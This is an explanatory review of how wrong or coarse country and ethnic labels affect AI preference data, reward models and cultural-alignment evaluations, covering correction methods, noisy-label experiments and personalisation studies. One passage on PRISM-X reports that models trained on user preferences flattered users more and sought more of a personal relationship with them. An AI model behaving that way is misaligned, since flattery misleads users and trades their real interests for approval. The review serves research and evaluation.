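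Some training data is insensitive to small errors because it records only each group's most popular answer. Ramesh and colleagues built their data this way from surveys in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They paired the most common answer in each country with another chosen at random. Under this rule, B's preferred response would be Y whether its measured support for X was 30% or 43%, but would switch to X once support passed 50%.

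### Correcting for errors with a checked sample

To correct the results, a researcher needs a validation sample, a smaller set of raters whose recorded label and true group are both known. To find proxy errors, the researcher has to ask raters about the trait the label was meant to indicate, such as the culture they identify with.

If the sample gives the matrix in the example, the researcher can solve for the true number of people choosing X in each group, a and b:

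- 0.95a + 0.05b = 600
- 0.05a + 0.95b = 60

The solution is a = 630 and b = 30. Solving the same equations with 860 and 140 on the right-hand side gives group sizes of 900 and 100, so the corrected support for X is 70% in A and 30% in B. This method is called inverting the matrix because it reverses the multiplication.

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less certain. With 1,000 correctly labelled raters, B's support for X would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. After the correction it is about 6.5 points, so the researcher would need twice as many raters for the same precision. If 20% of each group were mislabelled, the standard error would be about 13 points, and the researcher would need more than eight times as many raters. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the equations have no unique solution.

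These figures depend on the researcher knowing the matrix exactly. If the true error rate is 5%, a check of 200 members of A could easily give a rate between 2% and 8%. A researcher who used 3% for A would estimate B's support for X at 37%, and one who used 7% would get 20%. With 10%, the equations give an impossible count of -7 people in B who chose X.

The researcher could instead check how many of the people labelled B really belong to B. According to *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, epidemiologists have used the first approach, the matrix method, since 1977. They call the second the inverse matrix method, and it dates from 1990. This second method can estimate the shares separately for people who chose X and people who chose Y, so it still works when errors are related to preferences. *Estimation and inference for causal spillover effects in egocentric-network randomized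 trials* (2023) notes that the matrix method is more precise when the outcome is rare and the validation sample is small.

The share of people labelled B who belong to B depends on the group sizes, so researchers can't reuse it for a dataset where those sizes differ. It is 68% in the example, but with the same error rates it would be 95% if the groups were equally large. Researchers can reuse a matrix of error rates by true group when group sizes differ, but only if the error rates are the same in the new dataset.

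Preference data often needs correcting for several traits at once. *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (2025) extends the approach to regressions with more than one misclassified attribute, such as ethnicity and region. A developer could also build the correction into a reward model by treating each choice under label B as having a 68% chance of coming from group B and a 32% chance of coming from group A. This would still require a good validation sample.

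### Bounds and robust training

Without a reliable matrix, a researcher can calculate a range instead. Suppose she knows that 45 of the 140 people labelled B belong elsewhere, but not which ones or what they chose. Of the 60 who chose X, between 15 and 60 could be real members of B, so support for X among the 95 real members is between 16% and 63%, and she can't tell which response most of them prefer. If only seven of the 140 belonged elsewhere, the range would be 40% to 45%.

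Wang, Guo and colleagues study classifiers trained under a fairness rule, such as one requiring the classifier to correctly identify high earners equally often in every group. They show that if the rule holds for the recorded groups, a true group can violate it by at most the total variation distance between the group's real members and the people labeled as members. This distance is the largest difference in how common any characteristic is between the two sets of people. They also show that it is no larger than the share of real members who are mislabeled, as long as the group's recorded size equals its true size.

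That condition fails in the worked example. Only 5% of B's members carry the wrong label, but the measured support for X is off by 13 points because B's label covers 140 people instead of 100. For the label to cover 100 people, only five members of A, or about 0.6%, could carry it. A researcher who checks only the labels of a small group's members could seriously underestimate the error.

They also propose two training methods that make the rule hold for the true groups. One requires the model to satisfy the rule for every possible group within a set distance of the recorded one. The other uses a validation sample to estimate how likely a person with each label is to belong to each true group, then requires the model to satisfy the rule for the worst assignment that fits those probabilities.

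They tested both methods by predicting which people in American census data earned over $50,000 and which credit card holders in Taiwan would default, after randomly changing 10% to 50% of the group labels. As more labels were changed, ordinary training still satisfied the rule for the recorded groups but violated it more for the true ones. Both robust methods satisfied it for the true groups on average at every noise level, but made more prediction errors, especially the first. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) applies a robust method to images and uses a model to estimate the share of wrong labels, so nobody has to check them by hand.

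Newer methods for learning group preferences mostly address the majority's dominance of training, a separate problem that occurs even when the labels are right. Ramesh and colleagues give more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst, which improved results for the worst-served group in their five-country test. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) requires a reward model to match human preferences about equally often in each demographic group. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's data, then continues training it with the minority's data.

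These methods rely on correct labels, so errors could undermine each of them. In the worked example, nearly a third of the minority data for the last step of *PAFO* would come from members of A. Mixing people who disagree also makes a group harder to fit, so a method that favours the worst-fitted group might give extra weight to the group labelled B partly because it includes members of A.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that guarantees a minimum result for every group and lets people belong to several groups at once. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group would have been 8% more satisfied with its best fixed choice than with the trained system. For a method that ignored groups, the gap was 28%. The guarantee weakens as groups get smaller: for a group a tenth the size, the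 error term is about three times as large. The method also needs people's group membership both in training and in use. If the labels are wrong, the guarantee applies to everyone labeled as part of a group, including people mislabeled into it, rather than to the group's true members.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Nobody appears to have changed a known share of raters' country or ethnic labels, retrained a reward model and measured the effect on each group's preferences. The dilution and reversal in the worked example are therefore only calculated effects, though several experiments have tested related ones.

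In the closest study of label errors, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which of four films a person would watch next. They sorted viewers into ten clusters by profile and compared the reward for each answer with the usual rewards for the viewer's cluster. Then they replaced some of the cluster labels with random ones.

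| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| 25% | 75.2% | 11.7 points |
| 50% | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| 75% | 73.9% | 18.7 points |
| 100% | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| Standard training without clusters | 71.9% | 12.5 points |

With 75% of the labels replaced, the method kept more than half of its advantage in accuracy. But with 75% or more replaced, the gap between clusters was about 50% larger than under standard training, although Wang, Peters and colleagues describe it as returning towards that level. Very poor labels therefore seem to have made the results less equal than using no labels, though the table gives no margins of error.

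This experiment probably understates the risk for preference data. The reward depended on which film the viewer had watched, and the cluster label affected only the scale on which the method judged that reward. One person's choices never counted as another group's preference, as they do when a rater is labeled with the wrong group.

Experiments on image and text classifiers have mixed results. Stromberg and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, the benefit of giving small groups more weight shrinks to nothing as random label errors increase. One reason is that errors make a small group look larger, so it gets less extra weight. In their model, a group that makes up 2% of the data appears to make up 6.6% when 10% of the labels are wrong. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the benefit fell sharply with only 5% to 10% of labels wrong, but on a dataset of bird pictures with balanced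 groups, even high error rates had little effect. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) presents a method that compresses datasets while trying to keep them fair, and the method still beat its baseline with 50% of labels wrong.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) compared models that predict annotators' judgments with a control that shuffled people randomly among demographic groups, keeping group sizes roughly the same. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) gives random groups as an example of a control for models aligned to a group's opinions, and acknowledges that its own results can't separate the effect of the demographic label from other properties of the data. Shuffling all the labels can show whether they carry useful information, but not how much of that information is lost when 5% of the labels are wrong.

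Leaving a label out may do less damage than guessing it. *FairSplit* (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of celebrities and measured the gap between two groups in how often it gave a positive prediction. The gap was 52.8 points with standard training. FairSplit's method reduced it to 28.0 points when 30% of the group labels were missing, but when 30% were wrong the gap was 53.1 points, no better than standard training. The missing labels were chosen at random, but in PRISM, people who described themselves by nationality were more likely to end up without an ethnic group. Removing those people could bias the results in a way this experiment did not test.

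## What coarse and wrong labels do to models and their evaluation

Researchers have tested the effects of coarse labels much more often than those of wrong ones. In a typical experiment, the researcher adds "I am from India" to a prompt, so the label can't be false, though it may reveal little about what a particular Indian wants. Wrong labels matter mainly in studies that use real raters, whose recorded countries may be outdated or invented.

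### Content that only one group considers unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues used country labels to find content that a dataset would record as safe if it left out one group of raters. They call an item culturally sensitive if people in exactly one quadrant of the Inglehart–Welzel map would probably judge it unsafe. The method has four steps:

1. Each rater goes into the quadrant of their recorded country, which depends on whether the country scores above or below zero on each of the map's two axes.
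2. A quadrant counts for an item only if it supplied at least three ratings, and not all from people of the same gender or age group. In some datasets, they can't all come from one ethnic group either.
3. From these ratings, the researchers estimate H, the probability that most people in the quadrant would judge the item unsafe.
4. They multiply a quadrant's H by the probability that the majority in every other quadrant would judge the item safe.

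For the first of four quadrants, this gives

S = H₁ × (1 − H₂) × (1 − H₃) × (1 − H₄).

An item is culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant. One example is a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries judged it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. The method initially treats every level of disapproval as equally likely, so H is 0.5⁹ = 0.002 for the secular group and 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984 for the traditional group. With only these two quadrants, S for the traditional group is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.98.

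| Dataset | Items compared | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 123 | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 130 | 13.1% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 174 | 11.1% |
| NLPositionality | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| D3 | 4,453 | 485 | 10.9% |
| Severity | 66 | 2 | 3.0% |

In 484 of these 915 cases, the only objection came from the quadrant with traditional and survival values, which includes India. In their conclusion, Saakyan and colleagues describe the result as roughly 10% of unsafe items, but it is roughly 10% of all the items they could compare, including safe ones.

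Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the overall share to about 3%. Some of the items that drop out may have passed the lower threshold by chance. Suppose two quadrants supply three raters each, and every rater has the same 30% chance of judging an item unsafe. The rule would flag 17% of such items at 0.5 and 2% at 0.7, even though the quadrants don't differ. Most of the datasets have more raters per item, which reduces this problem except where opinion is almost evenly split. Repeating the count with raters randomly reassigned to quadrants would show how many items pass by chance alone.

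The true share could also be higher, because a dataset doesn't show what people in a quadrant without raters would have objected to. DICES-990, for example, has raters from only two of the four quadrants.

A wrong country entry can move a rater's vote to another quadrant, and in a small quadrant one vote may decide the result. If one of a quadrant's three raters belongs elsewhere, the quadrant has too few ratings to count. Correct labels can also mislead, because all of DIVE's raters live in the United Kingdom or the United States, and someone who left India as a baby is still counted in India's quadrant.

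Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could stand in for missing raters. They trained two small models and prompted two others to predict each quadrant's judgment. The models beat a rule that always answers "unsafe" on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, which has raters from all four quadrants. Larger models might do better. A trained model was more useful for finding items to show to a wider range of people. It distinguished culturally sensitive items from unanimously safe ones with an F1 of 0.72.

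### Whether naming the country improves the match

Country labels are useful in practice because they usually bring a model's answers closer to those of the country's population. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, using 13 combinations of country and language. They compared four kinds of prompt. In one, they only asked the question in a language of the country. In the other three, they named the country and either said that the user came from there, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

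The table shows how much closer the model's answers were to the survey with each prompt than with plain English questions. The scale for closeness runs from 0 to 1, and a negative change means the answers moved further away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
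| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

Naming the country helped in 11 of 12 cases, while language alone helped only Gemini. The gains were modest. Asking for a prediction removed about a fifth of GPT-5.4's initial distance of 0.343 and about 6% of Claude's. Gains were largest on topics such as religion and gender roles, where national differences are well known, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy.

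*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study of OpenAI's models, also recommends naming the country. Doing so improved the match for 71–81% of the countries and territories studied, and failed to help or made the match worse for the rest.

These results assume that the label is correct, but a model that follows correct labels will presumably follow wrong ones too. When GPT-5.4 was asked to predict the answers of people in a given country, its answers shifted by 0.261 on average from its usual ones. If a user's profile listed the wrong country, the model's answers might shift just as far towards those of people in that country. Models that adapt more strongly would then serve correctly labelled users better and mislabelled users worse.

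### What adaptation does to individuals

A model can match a country better without better matching the people in it. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the distribution of a country's answers. On a question with ordered options, the single answer closest to that distribution is the median, so a model could get the best possible score by giving every Nigerian user the median Nigerian answer.

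To test whether models do something like this, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, asked seven models to predict how a sample of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents had answered 55 questions. In one condition, the models received no information about the person. In another, they received a profile with age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. The profile did not include the country, so respondents from Japan and Pakistan had the same label, "Asia".

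The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between the model's answers and the person's. They also calculated a homogenisation rate, the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer than their own to a demographic group's median answers. When they substituted another member of the same group for the model, the rate was about 50%.

| Model | Correlation, no profile | Correlation, profile | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
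|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, and all five had a homogenisation rate above 50%. To test whether the groups mattered, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the respondents' group labels 10,000 times. For these five models, the real labels gave a significantly higher homogenisation rate than the shuffled ones on all six attributes.

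Without a profile, GPT-5.1 gave the same answers for all 1,000 people, and these had an average correlation of 0.584 with the respondents' own answers. Adding the profile raised this to only 0.613. A model can therefore achieve a high correlation of this kind without any knowledge of the individual.

A good forecaster with so little information would also pull answers towards the centre. Someone who knows only that a respondent is a 45-year-old middle-class graduate in Asia will usually make the smallest error by guessing a typical answer. A forecaster who always gave the group's median would have a homogenisation rate of nearly 100%. Zhong and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with profiles and still had a rate of 69.4%, so a search for accuracy can't explain its behaviour. This is a fair point about that model, but it is weaker evidence about the five models whose accuracy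 rose. Whatever the cause, a user who differs from her group gets answers better suited to the group than to her.

Giving the models a conversation instead of a profile lowered the homogenisation rate for all seven. Most of these conversations were synthetic, with one model playing the respondent and asking another for career or investment advice. But accuracy usually fell too. GPT-5.1's correlation was 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones, both lower than with no information. Its answers had moved away from the group but no closer to the person. In a test with 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models moved significantly away from the group centres, but the test did not measure whether they had moved towards the participants' own values.

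Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off for countries in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They tested 26 models on survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Asking the models how an average person from a country would respond brought them closer to the country's mean answer, but it also narrowed the range of their answers and moved their overall distribution slightly further from the human one.

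### Prompt language as a label

A chatbot always has the text of a user's message but often doesn't know the user's country, so developers might hope that the language alone would lead it to suitable values. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to separate the two signals by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Some prompts included the sentence "I am from" followed by a country, and some were in that country's language. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first).

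| Country | Own language, no country stated | Own language, country stated | English, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |

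Stating the country changed the score by 0.25 points on average, and in seven of nine countries it made the advice less individualist. Changing the language while keeping the stated country made about half as much difference.

These averages hide differences between the models. When the country was stated, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. The evidence for both language effects is weak after allowing for three separate tests. If the effects are real, writing the same message in Korean instead of English could lead one chatbot to give more weight to the family and another to give it less.

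Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people's own values, with the largest gap for Nigeria. This comparison is much less reliable because the survey benchmarks contain impossible or inconsistent values. On divorce, Nigeria's average is at the bottom of the scale and Japan's is at the top, which would require every respondent in each country to have chosen the same extreme answer. India's benchmark on women's careers is 2.08 in the text but 1.00 in the published table. The comparison between languages and stated countries doesn't depend on these benchmarks.

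The language of a prompt can also weaken the effect of a correct country label. Zahraei and colleagues wrote prompts naming each of 14 Arabic-speaking countries, whose populations differ considerably in surveys. The models gave identical responses for all 14 on 46.5% of the questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic. When the prompt asked how an average person from the country would respond, switching to Arabic reduced the standard deviation between countries by 33.5%. Iraq and Sudan, for example, received nearly identical answers.

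Part of the explanation may lie in the models' internal features. Zahraei and colleagues found one that identified Arabic prompts with an F1 of about 0.77, but the best features for individual countries reached only 0.13 to 0.21. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish also made the models' answers less accurate on average. The researchers can't tell whether this reflects weaker cultural knowledge or weaker command of the language.

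*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models that are better at a language represent its speakers better. It covered English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, and treated a Danish prompt as if it came from a Dane. It asked each model to imagine a survey of random people on a topic, then compared the share of imagined respondents in favour with the share in the World Values Survey.

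Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills were also better aligned in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. Skill and alignment had no significant relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models were less aligned. Five of the six models in the study matched American values better than Dutch ones when they answered in Dutch, and three did the same in Danish. None did so in Portuguese, but the local values for that language combined Portugal and Brazil, which differ noticeably. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the pattern may have changed.

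Language shows the same weakness as a label in JEV, a much newer system. JEV was released in September 2026 and returns a probability for each answer option instead of generating text. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave it the Values Survey Module, social psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire on six dimensions of national culture. When they described the respondent as Saudi instead of American, JEV's answers moved towards the published Saudi profile. In English, the answers moved by 87% of the published difference between the two countries, but in Arabic they moved by only 62%.

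When no respondent was described, asking in Arabic did not produce Saudi answers. Only one of the six dimensions moved in the expected direction in the main version of the test. The wording of the questions also seemed to matter more than the language of the description. Arabic questions reduced the Saudi–American difference by about 30 percentage points, while an Arabic description of the respondent reduced it by about 4. Asseri and Asseri used only one translation, so they can't say whether Arabic itself or the translators' phrasing caused the effect.

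### A good score without adaptation

A model can match a country well without having adapted to it. Suppose the world average on some scale is 50, country A scores 54 and country B scores 80. A model that answers 50 for every country misses A by 4 points and B by 30, so it looks much better aligned with A. If it then adapts to B and answers 70 for that country, it still misses B by 10 points and looks better aligned with A, although it has adapted only to B.

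India was in the position of country A in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* by Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), who asked ten models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models' answers for all 20 clustered near the middle of the scales. Their scores for India were the closest to the published ones, but mainly because India is close to the world average.

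To correct for this, the researchers divided a country's distance from the world average by the models' distance from the country:

deviation ratio = distance of the country from the world average ÷ distance of the models from the country.

In the invented example, a model that always answers 50 gets a ratio of 1 for both countries (4 ÷ 4 and 30 ÷ 30), and a model that answers 70 for B gets a ratio of 3 there. Of the 20 countries evaluated, the United States came first with a ratio of 1.99. India fell to fourth with 1.02, very close to the 1 that a model would get by ignoring the country and giving the world average. Fifteen countries were below 1, so the world average would have been a better guess for them than the models' answers.

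The corrected ranking is also unreliable, because each of the questionnaire's six scores includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and nobody has published the constants used for the official country scores. Adding 20 points to a constant would move all the models' scores on that dimension by 20 without changing any answer. India could become the best or the worst match depending on the constants chosen. Asseri and Asseri point out that the distance between a model's scores and a country's published scores therefore has no definite value. They avoided this problem by comparing two sets of answers from the same model, such as those for Saudi and American respondents, because the constants then cancel out.

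Refusals can also distort a score, since evaluators usually leave them out. In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, the models' answers to sensitive questions were most accurate for Palestine, which also had the highest refusal rate. The researchers also extracted the probabilities that the models assigned to the possible answers when refusing. On average, these were closer to the survey responses than the answers the models gave freely, so a low or missing score does not always mean that a model lacks the knowledge.

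### Scores that change with the format

Some differences in how closely a model matches two countries are so small that a trivial change to the questionnaire could reverse them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

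Indirect questions also gave unstable results. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in contrasting styles, such as more individualist or more collectivist, and asked models which version they preferred. When a model had to explain its reasoning before choosing, its preference between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Testing one cultural dimension also revealed little about the others. When the researchers grouped countries using only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups resembled those from all six barely better than chance.

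When told to answer as people from particular countries, the models gave answers that were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.9. By this measure, someone who wanted to know what Indonesians think would have learned more from a survey of Turks than from a model told to answer as an Indonesian. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because national averages are rarely extreme, while a model that picks one option often gives an extreme answer.

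The answer options given to a model can create a preference. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that the model valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries using a scale without a neutral option and also found unequal preferences. When they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time.

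Inconsistency also limits how high a model can score. If a model's answers correlate at only 0.36 with its own answers when someone repeats the questions, their correlation with a country's answers can't normally exceed about 0.6, the square root of 0.36. Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's consistency predicted its alignment better than its language skills did. An apparent gain in cultural alignment may therefore mean only that a newer model answers more consistently.

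Comparisons within one model seem more robust. Asseri and Asseri sent their questions to JEV in eight formats, varying such things as the order of the options and the description of the respondent. The size of the Saudi–American difference varied, but its overall direction was the same in all eight. This evidence comes from one unusual model and two very different countries, and smaller national differences may not hold across formats.

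### Cultures presumed from names

In everyday use, a chatbot may give a user a cultural label that nobody supplied, treating her name as evidence of her culture. It can learn the name from a message, a CV she uploads or its stored memory of earlier conversations. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them a user's name along with ordinary requests for suggestions, and found strong cultural assumptions in the responses for names from several cultures.

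Results from bias tests that use names may not apply to other signals of identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that conclusions about bias depend on which cue the researchers use. A chatbot that reacts strongly to a Nigerian name might react differently to the sentence "I am from Nigeria", so a developer who tests only one could miss a problem with the other.

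Guessing someone's background from their name is a proxy error when the name is correct but the guess is wrong. "Kavitha" is common both in southern India and among Sri Lankan Tamils. If a Kavitha who has never lived in India asks for family dinner ideas, a chatbot might suggest Indian dishes. Names also reflect parents' tastes, adoption and marriage, and a Danish woman who takes her Turkish husband's surname does not change her values by doing so.

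Users can correct this kind of mistake only if they notice it, and a list of restaurants or wedding customs doesn't show what the chatbot assumed about the person who asked. Kavitha would have to repeat her request under another name to find out.

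## Replacing or supplementing a single fixed label

A chatbot that guesses Kavitha's culture from her name has little other information about her. Developers could record more about people like her when those people rate responses, or learn from each person's choices instead of their group. They could also let the labeled communities choose the categories and correct the records.

### Recording more about each rater

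Suppose Kavitha joins a study as a rater in October 2026. Many datasets would give her one country. A fuller record might look like this:

| Attribute | Entry | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Sri Lanka | Platform profile | March 2021 |
| Nationality | French | Passport | March 2021 |
| Country of residence | France | Platform profile | March 2021 |
| Places lived | Sri Lanka for 24 years, then France for 20 | Study survey | October 2026 |
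| Location while rating | Singapore | Network address | October 2026 |
| Culture, in her own words | "Tamil from Jaffna, and French too" | Study survey | October 2026 |
| Ethnic group | Asian | Two researchers, from her own words | November 2026 |

The dates and sources help a researcher find wrong entries. The rater's profile was more than five years old when she rated the responses, but the survey confirms that she still lives in France. If she had moved to Canada in 2024 without updating her profile, the two answers would conflict, and the researcher could use the dates to decide which to trust. "Singapore" comes from a network address, so an analyst should not treat it as something she said about herself.

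The record also helps analysts find some proxy errors. An analyst who wants French norms can see that Kavitha spent her first 24 years outside France, and can check whether the result changes when raters like her are excluded. Because the record keeps her own description, "Tamil from Jaffna", an analyst can recode her as South Asian, Sri Lankan or Tamil, and can catch the mistake if a coder entered "Indian". Analysts would still miss a person who had bought someone else's account and lied consistently.

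Some entries go out of date much faster than others. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of PRISM's participants about two years after the original study. Of these, 76% used language models more often than before and 4% less often, so a label for frequency of use would have been wrong for about 80% of them. But after rereading what they wrote in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That figure may overstate how stable their preferences were, because people may readily endorse their own words, and 47% used the option to edit them.

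### Learning from each person's choices

A developer can also predict what a rater will prefer from that person's earlier choices, much as a film service makes recommendations from what someone has watched. The difficulty is that most raters supply only a few choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, deal with this by assuming that everyone's preferences are different mixtures of the same few reward functions. Their method has four steps:

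1. An existing reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. LoRe learns a formula that turns this list into a small number of rewards, R₁ to R_B, which all users share.
3. At the same time, it learns a set of weights for each user. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
4. For a new user, it keeps the shared rewards fixed and learns only the weights, using a few of that person's choices.

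User i's reward for response y to prompt x is

pᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y).

Training minimises

Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σ ln(1 + e^(−d)),

where nᵢ is the number of choices user i made and d is that user's reward for the chosen response minus the reward for the rejected one. The inner sum covers all of the user's choices. Each term is small when the Bradley–Terry model gives the actual choice a high probability. Dividing by nᵢ prevents people who rated many responses from dominating the result.

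Suppose there are two shared rewards, one for detail and one for brevity. A long answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for brevity, and a short answer scores 0 and 1. If Kavitha's weights are 0.2 for detail and 0.8 for brevity, her reward is 0.4 for the long answer and 0.8 for the short one, so the model predicts a 60% chance that she prefers the short one. Someone with the opposite weights would have an 80% chance of preferring the long one. Neither prediction uses a country or an ethnic group. The rewards LoRe learns aren't labeled "detail" or "brevity", and a researcher can only guess what they represent.

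Bose and colleagues tested the method on PRISM. They trained it on 643 participants and then adapted it to 643 others, with an average of about four choices per person. The table shows how often each method predicted which of two responses a person preferred. VPL and PAL are earlier personalisation methods.

| Method | People used in training | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 58.8% | 57.3% |
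| One model trained on everyone's choices | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

Two later studies of PRISM participants found much smaller benefits. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, predicted how people would rank responses in conversations the model had not seen. A model without personal information ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by only 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model that still treated everyone alike raised it by 1.11. This study and LoRe scored different sets of pairs, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But LoRe's 10-point advantage over a shared model might shrink if the shared model were better.

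Chen and colleagues found lasting differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded long answers. But the participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to measure these differences for individuals. When the researchers estimated a person's tastes separately from each half of that person's conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of just 0.02. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per rater, which should make individual estimates more reliable.

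*PRISM-X* tested personalisation by having the people themselves talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model. The second was a version of it trained on everyone's pooled preferences from PRISM, and the third was a version trained on PRISM with a small learned component for each person. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt.

| Model | Chosen as the best first answer | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
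|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on a diverse group of people, and individual tailoring added only about 1.5 points. Descriptions that gave only demographic traits, such as age, gender and employment, did worst, although much of the reason descriptions scored lower was that they produced shorter answers. Training on preferences also made the models flatter users more and seek more of a personal relationship with them. A model trained on someone's choices therefore learns what pleases them in a short test, which may not be what they would want on reflection.

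A history of choices also can't reveal a preference for something the person was never offered. Zhang and colleagues found that when models generated four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset.

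### What demographics add to a person's history

Demographic labels often add little if a rater's earlier judgments are available. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how 2,614 American raters would judge texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. Some versions received the rater's age, gender, race and education, some an identification number, and some both.

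For raters whose other judgments were in the training data, demographic traits improved the predictions, but the rater's number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For new raters, neither helped noticeably.

The traits mostly helped the model recognise individuals. The improvement was largest for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, and was not consistent for raters with common combinations. A researcher who tested only raters the model had already seen could mistake this for learning how a demographic group thinks. All the raters were American, so the study can't show whether country labels have the same effect.

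In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a rater's judgments and describe the person's values in plain language. They then used this profile to predict the person's other judgments. They also grouped raters by profile, without using demographic labels. In the DICES dataset, whose raters live in the United States and India, two such groups, one tolerant of offensive language and the other more sensitive to possible harm, predicted safety ratings better than country did. With four groups, the divisions cut across all the demographic categories almost evenly.

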